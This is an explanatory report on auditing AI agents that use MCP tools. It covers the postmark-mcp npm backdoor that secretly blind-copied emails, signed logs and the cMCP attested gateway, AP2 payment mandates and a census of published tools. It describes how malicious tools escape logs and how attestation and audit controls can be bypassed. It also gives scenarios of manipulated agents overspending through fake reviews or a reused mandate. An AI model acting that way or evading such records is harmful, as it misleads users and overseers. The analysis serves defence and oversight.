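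Several proposals would add annotations for this purpose. GitHub and OpenAI staff wrote one on trust and sensitivity after finding gaps while running MCP in production. If an annotation marked a tool as returning untrusted content, a client could require approval for any later call that might send data out. In April 2026, Model Context Protocol published the charter of the Tool Annotations Interest Group, which can only make recommendations. The questions in the charter also include whether results should have annotations and whether annotations should be able to change between calls.

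The maintainers suggest asking whether each proposal is a hint or a contract. They argue that if a label is useful only when true, the protection belongs in access controls or the environment where the tool runs. A company that must prevent an agent from sending data out should block the connection.

### What the log would have shown about postmark-mcp

Callers can learn little about a deceptive tool from their own logs, as an attack in September 2025 showed. Postmark sends email for other companies' software, and its owner, ActiveCampaign, had put the code for an MCP server on GitHub. Someone copied the code and uploaded it as `postmark-mcp` to npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages.

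Koi, the security company that found the attack, reported that the first 15 versions of the package worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of outgoing emails to an address at giftshop.club. Postmark confirmed that the package impersonated it and that the backdoor was introduced in version 1.0.16, after 15 earlier versions. Postmark also said that it had no part in the package, that it had never published its own MCP server on npm, and that its email service was unaffected.

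The complete code of version 1.0.18, which appears in Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025), makes it possible to work out what each record would have contained:

| Record | Contents | Shows the blind copy? |
|---|---|---|
| The client's call | `sendEmail`, recipient, subject, text and any other arguments | No |
| The server's result | "Email sent successfully!", message ID, recipient, subject | No |
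| The server's own log output | Recipient and subject, then the message ID | No |
| The server's request to Postmark | All the email's fields, including the blind-copy address | Yes |

The `sendEmail` tool had no argument for blind copies, so the model couldn't have requested one or noticed it. The tool also had no annotations, so under the cautious defaults a client should have asked the user to approve each message. But the user would have seen the correct recipient and approved an email that also went to the attacker.

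The user's computer sent an ordinary request to Postmark, which delivered the extra copy, so the computer didn't need to contact giftshop.club. Blocking that domain at the company's network boundary, as Snyk recommended, therefore wouldn't have stopped the copies. Snyk also advised searching email logs for blind copies to the domain, which was more useful because those logs were the independent record where the company could see what had happened.

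The published accounts overstate some details. Koi wrote that the package copied every email, but in version 1.0.18 the extra line is in `sendEmail` and not in `sendEmailWithTemplate`, so messages sent from templates weren't copied. Koi also warned that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious, but this package turned malicious within two days. It first appeared on 15 September according to Snyk's timeline, and The Hacker News (2025) dates the malicious version to 17 September.

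The number of stolen emails is unknown. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% led to active use, and guessed that each of the resulting 300 organisations sent 10 to 50 emails a day. That gives 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Paubox, an email security vendor, reports only 1,643 downloads in total before the package's removal, and a download doesn't show that anyone used the package.

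### Tools with the same name

The copied package shared its name with the genuine server, and names are poor identifiers even when nobody intends to deceive. Microsoft's researchers examined 1,470 servers from two registries, Smithery and Docker MCP Hub, and found 775 tools that shared a name with another tool. The most common name, `search`, appeared on 32 servers. Eleven servers had an `execute_query` tool, nine had `send_message` and eight had `execute_command`. A log entry that gives only the name `execute_command` could therefore refer to a tool on any of eight servers in that survey alone.

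Some software already handles name collisions. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a code library for building agents, reports an error if two servers offer tools with the same name. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, adds a unique prefix to each tool's name, as the MCP specification recommends. Microsoft wants the protocol to adopt formal namespaces, so that each tool's full name would include the group it belongs to. This would prevent accidental collisions, but an impostor could still use someone else's namespace unless a registry controlled who could publish under it.

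A local server such as postmark-mcp has no network address to identify it, and the details it reports about itself are little help. The malicious version 1.0.18 reported its name as `postmark-mcp` and its version as 1.0.0. Apart from the malicious code, Snyk found no notable change from the clean version 1.0.15, so the server probably reported the same version number before and after the attack. The package's author field even named the developer who later signed Postmark's post about its official server.

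An auditor would need the log to record the registry that supplied the package, the account that published it, the exact version and a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the files). With those details, an investigator could have separated clean installations from compromised ones as soon as Koi published its report.

### Registry checks, pinned versions and signed releases

Shi and colleagues want registries to require evidence that a tool's description matches its code, and to reject clear mismatches before publication. A check like DCIChecker would probably stop the echo tool that leaked a secret key. About 4% of the study's flags were mistakes, so the check would also wrongly reject some tools, and developers would need a way to appeal.

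Such a check has to be repeated for every release. The first 15 versions of postmark-mcp would have passed, and only a check of version 1.0.16 could have found the blind copy. DCIChecker reads only Python, so it could not have checked this package, which was written in JavaScript. A tool can also pass the check and still be unsafe, for example if it deletes files and its description says so.

Registries and databases can warn about packages that someone has already found to be malicious. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) lists postmark-mcp as malicious from version 1.0.16, but the record dates from 26 September, nine days after that version came out. By then the package was no longer on npm. Koi points out that deleting it did not affect the copies already installed, which continued to send emails to the attacker.

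Pinning means installing one exact version and staying on it until someone decides to upgrade. A company that had pinned version 1.0.15 wouldn't have received the malicious line, but one that first installed the package on 18 September and pinned the latest version would have kept it. Pinning also delays security fixes, so someone has to review new versions, preferably by reading what changed. The malicious change was a single line in a readable file, but a large update would take much longer to review.

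A signed release lets a user check which account published a package and whether anyone has altered it since, which protects against tampering with a genuine developer's files. The postmark-mcp attacker published from his own account and could have signed every version, including the malicious one. A signature would have helped only users who knew that Postmark's releases should come from a different account. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, makes a similar objection in *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) to npm's plans for stronger logins and trusted publishers, which don't stop people from installing an unofficial package. It notes that using the genuine server from GitHub would have avoided this attack.

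Postmark has since released an official npm package under ActiveCampaign's own prefix, which makes the publisher easier to recognise. All 24 of its tools now have annotations for read-only, destructive and repeatable behaviour, and the package pins its three dependencies to exact versions. The server also passes the connecting client's name and version to Postmark, so agent traffic can be separated from other use in Postmark's logs. The server's own logs mask email addresses by default, except for their first and last characters. This protects customers' privacy, but an investigator looking for a misdirected invoice would need Postmark's logs or a setting that keeps full addresses.

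These remedies work best for software that a company installs itself. The operator of a remote server can change its code at any time, and the customer has no package to pin or inspect. To establish which code is running, the customer needs attestation, a statement signed by the machine's hardware. The customer can also save the server's tool list and check it for changes, but this wouldn't catch a change like the one in postmark-mcp, where the new line didn't change the tool's name or arguments.

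## Signed records that outsiders can verify

Whoever keeps an ordinary log can edit it. If Northfield complains that invoice 1042 never arrived, the company that ran the agent can produce an entry with the right address. Northfield can't tell whether the company wrote that entry on the day of the email or on the day of the complaint. Siddique (2026), in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, calls such a record "exactly as trustworthy as the party who kept it". Trace identifiers don't help, because anyone who can edit the log can edit them too.

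To convince Northfield, the record has to reveal any later changes, even ones the company made. Several cryptographic methods that long predate AI agents can do part of this.

### Hash chains

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, and changing one character produces a completely different one. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256-bit fingerprints. Finding a different text with the same fingerprint by guessing would take about 2^256 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

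A hash chain ties each record to all the records before it:

```
h_i = H(h_(i-1) || r_i)
```

Here r_i is record number i, h_i is its fingerprint, H is the hash function and || joins two pieces of text. The chain begins with a fixed value, h_0.

Suppose the company's log of the Northfield errand has three records, and a manager later edits the second to make it look as if the address book had the wrong address. The fingerprints below are invented and shortened to four characters.

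| Record | Original contents | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_mailbox` returned the clerk's message | 4f1c | 4f1c |
| 2 | `find_contact` returned accounts@northfield.example | a93e | c658 |
| 3 | `send_email` went to pay@north-field.example | 07d2 | e1b0 |

Record 3's fingerprint changes even though the manager didn't touch that record, because the calculation includes the fingerprint of record 2. If the manager leaves the stored fingerprints alone, anyone who recalculates them will find a mismatch at record 2. If the manager replaces them, the log is consistent again, and only someone who saved the original value 07d2 can detect the edit.

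A hash chain protects against tampering by the log's keeper only if someone else holds a recent fingerprint. This takes little storage, since a 32-byte fingerprint covers every earlier record. But the keeper can still delete or rewrite any records added after the last fingerprint was shared.

### Signatures and Merkle trees

A digital signature shows who produced a fingerprint. The signer creates signatures with a private key and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check them. If the company signs 07d2 and sends it to Northfield on the day of the email, it can't later present a log that ends in e1b0 without contradicting its own signature.

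If Northfield never received the signed fingerprint, the signature offers little protection against the company. The company still has the private key, so it can rewrite the chain and sign the new version. AgenTrust, an open-source project, raises this objection to ordinary logging software in *Hardware-attested MCP runtime*, arguing that anyone who holds the software's signing key can later rebuild a valid chain.

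Hash chains are also inconvenient for an outsider who wants to check one record. To connect the first record of a million to the latest fingerprint, Northfield would need the 999,999 later records, which concern other customers. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the records in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one fingerprint remains. For four records with fingerprints a, b, c and d, that final fingerprint, the root, is:

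```
root = H( H(a || b) || H(c || d) )
```

To check that the third record is in the log, Northfield calculates c from the record. It also needs two hashes from the company, d and H(a || b), which form an inclusion proof. It can then recalculate the root and compare it with the one the company signed, without seeing anyone else's records. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of n records needs about log2(n) hashes. For a million records, that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

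### Events that nobody recorded

All of these methods protect only what the logging program records. If the agent sends two emails and the program records one, it can chain and sign that single record and every check will succeed. Consecutive numbering exposes a deletion only if the program had already numbered the missing record. A sorted Merkle tree can prove that the log has no entry for a second email, but the agent may still have sent one.

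Outsiders can sometimes prove that a log is incomplete. If the mail server gives every recipient a signed receipt, and Northfield's competitor produces one that matches no entry in the log, an entry is missing. But Northfield can't prove that its log is complete, because nobody may have kept a receipt for some missing event. An investigator is therefore often better off with ordinary records from two parties who distrust each other than with a perfectly sealed record from one.

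The methods also don't establish that a record was true when it was written. A server could sign an "Email sent" entry without having sent the email.

### The cMCP gateway

AgenTrust launched Confidential MCP (cMCP) as a developer preview on 23 June 2026 to try to protect the log from the company that runs the gateway. cMCP uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor. The processor encrypts the memory of programs there so that the machine's owner and operating system can't read or change them. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which code is running in that area. Anyone can check the signature against the chip maker's published keys.

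According to AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)*, the project's documentation, the Northfield email would pass through the gateway as follows:

1. Before accepting any calls, the gateway calculates hashes of its code, its configuration and the company's policy. This is called measurement, and the processor binds the result into the attestation.
2. The agent sends the `send_email` call to the gateway instead of the mail server. A program in the protected area applies the policy and allows the call, blocks it or removes part of it.
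3. The gateway adds the call and the decision to a hash chain. It forwards the call if the policy allows it.
4. At the end of the session, the gateway signs a record, which AgenTrust calls a TRACE Claim, with a key that never leaves the protected area.
5. Northfield's auditor checks the record offline with AgenTrust's verification program.

The signed record has several parts that the auditor can check:

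| Part of the record | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|
| Hardware type and measurement | Whether genuine hardware ran the expected gateway |
| Hash of the policy | Whether the approved rules were in force |
| Start, end and length of the hash chain | Whether anyone altered or removed entries |
| List of calls | The tool, type of data and decision for each call |
| Signature | Whether anyone changed the record afterwards |

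Measuring the policy helps auditors detect a fraud in which an administrator replaces the approved policy with a looser one, lets the agent run, and restores the original before the audit. An ordinary log would probably still show properly approved calls. In cMCP the looser policy would have a different hash, but the auditor needs the correct hash to notice the difference, so someone has to supply a trustworthy copy of the approved policy and of the gateway's code.

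The list of calls omits their arguments to protect privacy. For Northfield, it would show that the gateway allowed `send_email`, but it would not show the address. The auditor would need another record to settle the complaint.

### Where the hardware proof stops

The attestation covers the gateway but not the tool server. If the company had used the malicious `postmark-mcp` package behind cMCP, the auditor would have a valid record of permitted `sendEmail` calls and no sign of the blind copies. Siddique describes server attestation as later work. Metorial's *Attestable MCP Server* lists a different project that lets a client check the code running on a server through Intel's SGX hardware. This would help customers of remote servers, but the hardware will also attest to malicious code, so someone still has to read the code.

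The gateway also has no record of actions that bypass it, such as those an agent takes from a command line. AgenTrust's documentation describes an experimental sandbox for confining agents on Linux, which suggests that its developers recognise the problem.

Some of the gateway's settings weaken the evidence. In "silent" mode it evaluates the policy but neither logs nor blocks anything. The June documentation mentions measuring only the policy. The current version also measures the configuration, so an auditor who knows the approved value should be able to spot a change of mode. A software mode for machines without the special hardware produces records with a signature but no hardware proof, which brings back the problem of an operator who holds the signing key.

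Siddique argues that evidence should accompany each call, because the July 2026 revision of MCP removed sessions. But by default the gateway still signs one record per session, so if someone stopped it halfway through a session, the calls up to that point might never get a signed record. A company can configure the gateway to sign one record per call instead.

The hardware has weaknesses too. Siddique acknowledges that TEE.fail, an attack on the memory of recent processors, extracted attestation keys from fully patched AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX systems, two of the hardware types cMCP supports. The attackers placed a device costing under $1,000 between the processor and its memory. Someone with an extracted key could sign a false statement that the approved gateway had been running.

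The attack requires physical access to a machine, and Siddique limits cMCP's guarantee to remote attackers and rogue administrators without such access. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a company that keeps the gateway in its own server room, even though that company is the party Northfield has reason to doubt. The guarantee is more convincing when a cloud provider owns the machine, but Northfield then has to trust the provider as well as the chip maker.

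The software is also at an early stage. By late July, AgenTrust had tested its verification program on genuine AMD and Intel attestations from Microsoft's and Google's clouds, but not on genuine ones from the TPM, a separate security chip that the gateway can also use. Siddique wrote that only the signed record ever leaves the protected area. AgenTrust's current documentation is more cautious, and what the host machine can read also depends on the gateway's rules for outgoing traffic.

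Siddique's article appeared on the website of the Agentic AI Foundation, which also houses MCP. He doesn't state his connection to cMCP in it. He describes the project's plans in detail and invites others to join, so the article is best read as advocacy. Nearly all the claims about cMCP come from him or from AgenTrust, and an independent test would be stronger evidence.

Siddique says the software that produces the evidence is free, but the authority that vouches for it at scale would be commercial, much like the companies that issue website certificates. He concedes that this could concentrate trust in a few firms. The project also plans to enter its records in a public log, which AgenTrust's *TRACE v0.1* describes as an append-only Merkle registry. Outsiders could then catch an operator who showed different records to different people.

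### Receipts for what the agent tells the user

A record of tool calls doesn't show whether the agent's own statements are true. For example, an agent might tell the user that Northfield's accounts department confirmed receipt of the invoice, and cite a real email. Even if the log is intact, that email may concern a different task or say something else.

*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents EC-Agent, a system that links an agent's claim to its run. EC-Agent issues a receipt that combines four things in one hash: the exact wording of the claim, the passage cited for it, the ordered events of the run up to the answer, and the version of the source that the agent was allowed to see. A checking program recalculates all of these from the saved files. If someone moves a receipt to another claim or run, the hashes no longer match.

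The team tested this with 1,280 substitutions in which each part was valid on its own but belonged somewhere else. The checker detected 1,275 of them, or 99.6%. Simpler records did badly when the researchers moved a claim:

| What the agent's operator keeps | Moved claims detected |
|---|---|
| Citations only | 10.9% |
| Citations and a separate trace | 18.0% |
| Citations and a trace with a shared run number | 22.7% |
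| Joint receipts | 99.2% |

Checking the shared run number caught 94.5% of swaps between runs, but the number can't show which sentence of an answer a citation belongs to. MCP's trace identifiers can't show this either.

An intact receipt doesn't guarantee that its claim is true. In one test, the checker rejected all 144 receipts whose structure had been changed, for example by altering a quotation or reordering events. But a simple rule based on word overlap accepted all 16 test claims that shared many words with the cited passage but weren't supported by it.

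In a larger test, human reviewers judged 384 claim-passage pairs. Checking only that receipts were valid would have let through 93.8% of the unsupported claims. A stricter rule, which compares numbers, names, dates and contradictory words, reduced that to 7.3%. Cryptography can't show whether a passage supports a claim, so that requires a separate check.

Hu and colleagues also report a test with a language model, in which each policy ran 2,550 tasks three times. Between 99.8% and 99.9% of runs with receipts passed both a check of the saved files and a fresh rerun. Outsiders can't reproduce most of these results because the published package contains only one executable case, with two events, and the rest of the evidence is reported totals.

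On a set of 128 records, the receipts were bound to get perfect scores because the researchers copied each claim from the title of the cited document. Only 10 of those titles matched the correct answer.

The design assumes that the program recording the run is honest. The receipt's hash is computed after the answer, so a dishonest recorder could invent the events and then issue a valid receipt. Hu and colleagues suggest signed logs or hardware attestation as a remedy but didn't build either. Something like cMCP could provide part of that remedy, at least for tool calls.

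### Signed payment mandates

None of these records shows that a person wanted the agent to act. This matters most when the agent has a tool for spending money, as a growing number do. On 16 September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which is meant to give shops and banks evidence of the buyer's consent. Its central record is a mandate, a signed statement of what the user allows the agent to buy or pay.

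The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a checkout mandate, which shows the shop what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate, which shows the payment companies how much the agent may pay and to whom. Either can be open, with limits for a future purchase, or closed, with the details of a particular one. As the software vendor FARIGATE points out, descriptions of version 0.1 referred instead to intent, cart and payment mandates.

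Google released version 0.2 of AP2 when it announced that it was donating the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* dates the announcement to 28 April 2026. A FIDO working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is developing the payment specifications, with AP2 as a starting point rather than a finished standard. Nawrocki (2026), in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, notes that the donation also keeps Google closely involved in the field.

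TestingCatalog's *Google unveils AP2 open protocol for agent payments* reported that AP2 had over 60 participating organisations at launch, including American Express and Mastercard. Shops that use the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for shopping through agents, can also declare support for AP2 in their profiles. But a company can back AP2 or declare support for it without processing any payments through it, so neither measures how much AP2 is used.

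### One purchase with a $200 limit

AP2's documentation contains sample data for a purchase made while the user is away. The item in its *Agent Authorization* is a pair of limited-edition gold trainers, and its *Payment Mandate* sets a limit of 20,000 cents, or $200. Together, they could describe a user who tells her shopping agent to buy one pair from a named shop for no more than $200, and then leaves.

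The purchase follows the order in AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate names the item, the quantity and the shop. The payment mandate contains the $200 limit, the permitted payee and a hash of the checkout mandate. Both include the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
2. A trusted surface shows the terms to the user. This is a screen run by ordinary code, with no language model involved. The user confirms, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the surface signs both mandates. In the sample data the payment mandate expires after an hour.
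3. The agent finds the trainers for $199. The shop signs the cart, including the price.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for this cart and signs them with its own key. The payment mandate now names the shop, the card and an amount of 19,900 cents, and it includes a hash of the signed cart.
5. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, compares the closed payment mandate with the open one. The amount is within the limit, so it issues a payment token.
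6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop. The shop checks that the cart is the one it signed and that the item is allowed, and starts the payment.
7. The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this cart and signs a payment receipt. The shop signs a checkout receipt.

If the trainers had cost $201, the credential provider would have had to refuse and return an error receipt. If a shop or credential provider can't tell whether a purchase meets the limits, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the purchase herself.

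The signed evidence ends before settlement, when the money reaches the shop. According to an individual draft published through the IETF, the internet standards body, AP2 leaves settlement and refunds to the shopping protocol and the payment system. The receipt for a successful payment can include confirmation numbers from the processor and the card network, which an investigator can use to look up the settlement in those companies' records.

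AP2's documentation defines the price limit in whole cents, but an example on the same page gives a limit of "100.50" in US dollars. One program might read this as about $100 and another as about $1, and the signature would be valid either way.

### What each signature proves in a dispute

Suppose the user sees a charge of $199 on her statement and disputes it. The mandates and receipts contain signatures from several parties:

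| Signature | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's, on the cart | The shop offered these goods at this price | Whether the goods arrived |
| The user's or the agent provider's, on the open mandates | The signer vouched for the user's consent to these limits | Whether the user understood them |
| The agent's, on the closed mandates | Someone with the agent's key chose this purchase | Why the agent chose it |
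| The shop's, on the checkout receipt | The shop accepted or rejected the mandate | Whether the shop fulfilled the order |
| The processor's, on the payment receipt | The processor accepted or rejected the payment | Whether the money settled |

If the user claims that her limit was $150, the open payment mandate shows a different limit. If the shop sent the wrong shoes, the cart it signed shows what it promised. If it charged $249, the amount won't match the closed mandate. AP2 should make ordinary consumer disputes like these much easier to resolve.

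A claim that she never approved anything is harder to settle. AP2 allows two ways of signing on the user's behalf. The user may have a credential from an issuer that the shop and payment companies trust, such as a digital version of her payment card. Or the company that provides the agent may show her the terms and sign with its own key. In that case, the "user's" signature is the provider's statement that she consented. If she says the provider skipped the confirmation screen, the main evidence against her comes from the provider itself.

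The documents also have to be kept until the dispute. AP2 specifies how to check them but leaves retention, retrieval and dispute handling to others. The payment companies receive a hash of the cart, not its contents, so a bank that wants to know what the user bought may have to ask the agent's provider or the shop. The specification doesn't yet define an automatic way to do this.

### When the user is present or absent

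If the user is present, the agent takes the finished cart to the trusted surface, where she approves the trainers at exactly $199 and signs the closed mandates directly, so the purchase matches what she approved. AP2 acknowledges that a normal online checkout can often do the same job.

If the buyer is absent, she has approved a mandate that sets limits, and every purchase within them has valid signatures. The evidence is only as precise as those limits. For example, a fake review might persuade the agent to pay $199 for trainers that the same shop also listed for $120. The mandate would not help her, because it would prove only that she authorised a price of up to $200.

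The agent could also use one open mandate twice. Two purchases at $199 come to $398, but each passes the price check because it is below $200. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* recognises that a manipulated agent could do this. It forbids the agent to sign a second, overlapping purchase until it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected, and it requires developers to protect those receipts from the agent's language model. Wallets, card networks and payment processors are allowed, but not required, to reject overlapping mandates.

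This weakens the document's claim that checking the limits strictly bounds the worst financial outcome. The bound holds for each purchase, but it holds for the total only if the agent's own software or a payment company tracks what the agent has already spent. AP2's limits for repeated payments, such as a monthly frequency and an overall budget, require the same tracking.

### The Agentic Commerce Protocol

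OpenAI and the payments company Stripe announced a rival, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, on 29 September 2025, 13 days after AP2. An unofficial comparison, Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive*, describes the newer protocol as connecting a chatbot directly to a shop's checkout and to Stripe, which supplies a shared payment token. AP2 spreads the evidence among several companies and is meant to work with different payment methods.

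As described, the Agentic Commerce Protocol is simpler for a shop to adopt because it involves fewer parties and no chain of mandates. In a dispute, however, a customer would probably depend more on the records of OpenAI, Stripe and the shop. The two camps overlap somewhat, since a member from OpenAI co-chairs the FIDO Alliance group on agent authentication, which is also working on AP2.

### Proof of a call and proof of authority

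cMCP and AP2 both produce signed records, but they support different conclusions. If an agent pays for the trainers through a tool behind cMCP, the gateway's record can prove that it received the call and that the company's policy allowed it. The company wrote that policy. The record contains nothing signed by the cardholder, so an agent that spent her money without asking would leave the same evidence as one that asked.

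An open mandate has the opposite weakness. It can prove that the cardholder agreed to spend up to $200, but not that the agent ever found the trainers. Only the closed mandates and the receipts show that a purchase took place. A company that needs to prove both facts could keep both kinds of record, and if the gateway logged the hash of the signed cart, the hash would connect them.

AP2's designers suggest that mandates could authorise actions other than payments, and the specification lets developers define new types. For invoice 1042, an open mandate could name the file and limit the recipients to those in the company's address book. A mail server that checked mandates would then refuse to send the invoice to the address in the fraudulent message, but MCP doesn't require servers to check them. The user would also have to set the limits before knowing what the agent would find, which is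 easy for a price but much harder for an instruction such as "sort it out".

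## What 177,000 published tools show about the range of agent actions

Logs, signatures and mandates can help establish what one agent did for Northfield. They are of little use to a regulator who wants to know how many agents can now send invoices or spend money, because no regulator can collect every company's records. But many developers publish their MCP servers, so anyone can count the tools on them. Stein (2026) classified 177,436 of these tools in *How are AI agents used?* to estimate what agents can do and how that has changed. Stein works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and the University of Oxford.

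A count of tools measures an agent's action space, the set of actions its tools allow. It doesn't measure autonomy, which depends on how someone configures the agent, or the difficulty of the goals the agent can pursue, which depends on its model and memory.

### Collecting and sorting the tools

Stein searched GitHub for projects that mention "mcp server" and have at least one star (a user's bookmark), then added servers from the Smithery registry, for a total of 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and unstarred projects, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then removed entries that were only documentation or unrelated code, which left 19,388 servers. The model extracted each server's tools from its README, the page where the developer describes the project. The census therefore covers what developers wrote about their tools, including any inaccurate descriptions of the kind Shi and colleagues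 found.

Sonnet 4.5 then labelled each tool by its direct impact. Perception tools gather information, reasoning tools analyse it or make plans, and action tools change something outside the agent. In the Northfield errand, `read_mailbox` and `find_contact` are perception tools and `send_email` is an action tool.

The model also labelled each server as narrow-purpose or general-purpose. A narrow-purpose server gives access to a constrained environment, such as one company's booking system. A general-purpose server opens an unconstrained one, such as the web or a whole computer. Stein's examples cover all six combinations:

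| | Perception | Reasoning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow-purpose | Search for tickets on Ticketmaster | Work through biomedical questions | Send cryptocurrency through Coinbase |
| General-purpose | Search the internet | Check any website's accessibility | Operate a computer with mouse clicks |

To find out what work the tools support, Stein matched them to tasks in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. O\*NET lists 18,796 tasks, too many to fit in one prompt, so the model chose one of 12 broad fields, then one of about 33 groups within that field, then one of about 47 tasks within that group. This reduced the options it had to consider from 18,796 to about 92.

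O\*NET also asks workers how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and money. Stein used the answers, on a scale of 0 to 100, to rate the stakes of each occupation as low (below 50), medium (50 to 75) or high (above 75). Because the rating applies to the whole occupation, a tool that tidies a financial manager's spreadsheet can count as high-stakes even though its mistakes may be easy to correct. Stein found the same mismatch in medicine, where the published tools process images but don't authorise prescriptions.

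### Checking the labels

Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools or servers without seeing the model's answers. Stein reports how often they agreed with the model and gives Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several labellers beyond what chance would produce. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Label | Agreement with the model | Fleiss' kappa |
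|---|---|---|
| Perception, reasoning or action | 81% | 0.7 |
| Field of work, for whole servers | 78% | 0.32 |
| Narrow-purpose or general-purpose | 72% | 0.3 |

The labels for direct impact are fairly reliable, but those for generality are not. The model labelled about 21% of servers as general-purpose, so marking every server as narrow-purpose would match its labels about 79% of the time on a typical sample, more often than the validators did. The low kappa suggests that people also disagree with one another about what counts as an unconstrained environment.

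### Downloads as a stand-in for use

A published tool may have no users, so Stein weighted the tools by monthly downloads from npm and PyPI, npm's equivalent for Python packages. Download figures were available for 3,854 of the 19,388 servers.

The registries count downloads of a server, not calls to its tools, so Stein treated each download as one use of every tool on the server. For a month in which server *s* had *d* downloads, and offered *n* tools of which *a* were action tools, this amounts to:

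```
action share = Σ (d_s × a_s) / Σ (d_s × n_s)
```

Suppose 100 people download a mail server with two action tools and eight perception tools. The calculation adds 200 uses of action tools and 800 uses of perception tools, even if every agent only sends email. It also gives a server with many tools more weight than a server with few.

The top 1% of servers on npm, 13 packages in all, account for 79.3% of downloads, and the top 1% on PyPI account for 42.9%. Stein acknowledges that the overall trend could change noticeably if the model mislabelled one of these packages.

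Download counts also leave out remote servers, copies that companies store internally, and connectors that a chatbot's maker has already set up. Stein warns that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out. Stein checked them against Smithery's usage counts, which include remote servers. Software and other IT tools made up 80% of use on Smithery, compared with 90% of downloads, so the download data somewhat overrepresent programmers.

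### The shift from reading to acting

Of the published tools, 67% are for software development and other IT work, and servers for such work account for 90% of downloads. Business, finance and customer service come next, with 18% of tools and 5% of server downloads. About half of the downloads whose location Stein could trace came from the United States, but that figure covers only 528 servers on PyPI, whose users are mainly Western.

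What developers publish differs from what people install:

| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads, whole period |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |
| General-purpose, of any type | 14.3% | 45.4% |

Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of monthly use, measured by downloads. Among servers published by registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. *How are AI Agents used?*, the UK AI Security Institute's web summary of the study, gives the overall starting share as 24% instead of 27%.

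The true rise may have been steeper, because Stein used the README as it stood on 1 October 2025 for every server created before that date. If a server began with tools for reading and later added tools for writing, Stein counted its early downloads as if it already had both.

General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads over the same period. Stein attributes much of the shift towards action to tools for browser automation and computer control, such as Microsoft's Playwright server, which lets an agent operate a web browser. Earlier growth came from tools for particular software packages and, to a small extent, from code execution.

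A nine-point rise in general-purpose tools can't fully explain a 38-point rise in action tools. The kind of general-purpose tool people installed must also have changed. In November 2024, general-purpose tools had a larger share of downloads than action tools, so many of them presumably only read or analysed data. But over the whole period, 94% of general-purpose downloads were for servers that could act. Narrow-purpose action tools also contributed, since action tools ended with a larger share than general-purpose tools.

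The general-purpose share of published servers stayed near 21%, so the change was in what people installed. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, found a similar preference in GitHub stars, where two browser-automation projects stood out among the most popular servers. It attributes this partly to services that lack a usable interface for programs. An agent can use such a service's website instead, though reading whole pages is much less efficient.

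Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations such as computer systems administration. Stein singles out finance, where high-stakes occupations have more action tools than a curve fitted across all occupations would predict. But the curve explains only about 3% of the variation between occupations, so exceeding its prediction means little. The number of financial tools is a better reason to watch finance.

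### Servers that AI helped to build

The share of new servers with signs of AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein looked for four signs in a project's first 30 days: a credit naming an AI co-author, a settings file for a coding agent, a change made by an AI system's account, or a mention of a coding agent by name. Anthropic's Claude accounted for 69% of the servers with such signs.

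One sign of AI help was enough, so a server with a single AI-written correction counts the same as one that AI wrote entirely. But the method also misses a lot of AI help. Stein tested 197 projects with Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, which classified the READMEs of 85 as AI-generated. Stein's method had found signs of AI help in only 24 of those 85, though some developers probably had a chatbot write the README and wrote the code themselves.

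Part of the measured rise in AI use may come from developers changing how they use it. Code copied from a chatbot leaves no trace in a project's history, while many coding agents automatically add a credit. A developer who switched from a chatbot to an agent would therefore appear to have just started using AI. The increase is probably too large for this to explain all of it. Cheaper development with AI is one plausible reason the number of published tools grew from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 thirteen months later.

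### A trial with the Bank of England

The study was part of a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England to find early signs of agents making payments. The model rated each server's payment autonomy from 0 to 4. Level 1 servers can only show payment information, and level 2 servers can create a payment request. Level 3 servers pay through another company, such as Stripe, while level 4 servers pay directly, for example by sending cryptocurrency. Human validators agreed with the ratings 83% of the time.

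The number of servers that could execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein found a trend towards cryptocurrency, which worries regulators because cryptocurrency payments are hard to reverse and subject to weaker oversight.

The number of payment servers grew from 47 to 1,578, a factor of about 34, while the number of published tools of all kinds grew by a factor of about 36. The increase therefore isn't evidence that developers were turning to payments in particular, but anyone who wanted to let an agent make payments had many more ways to do so.

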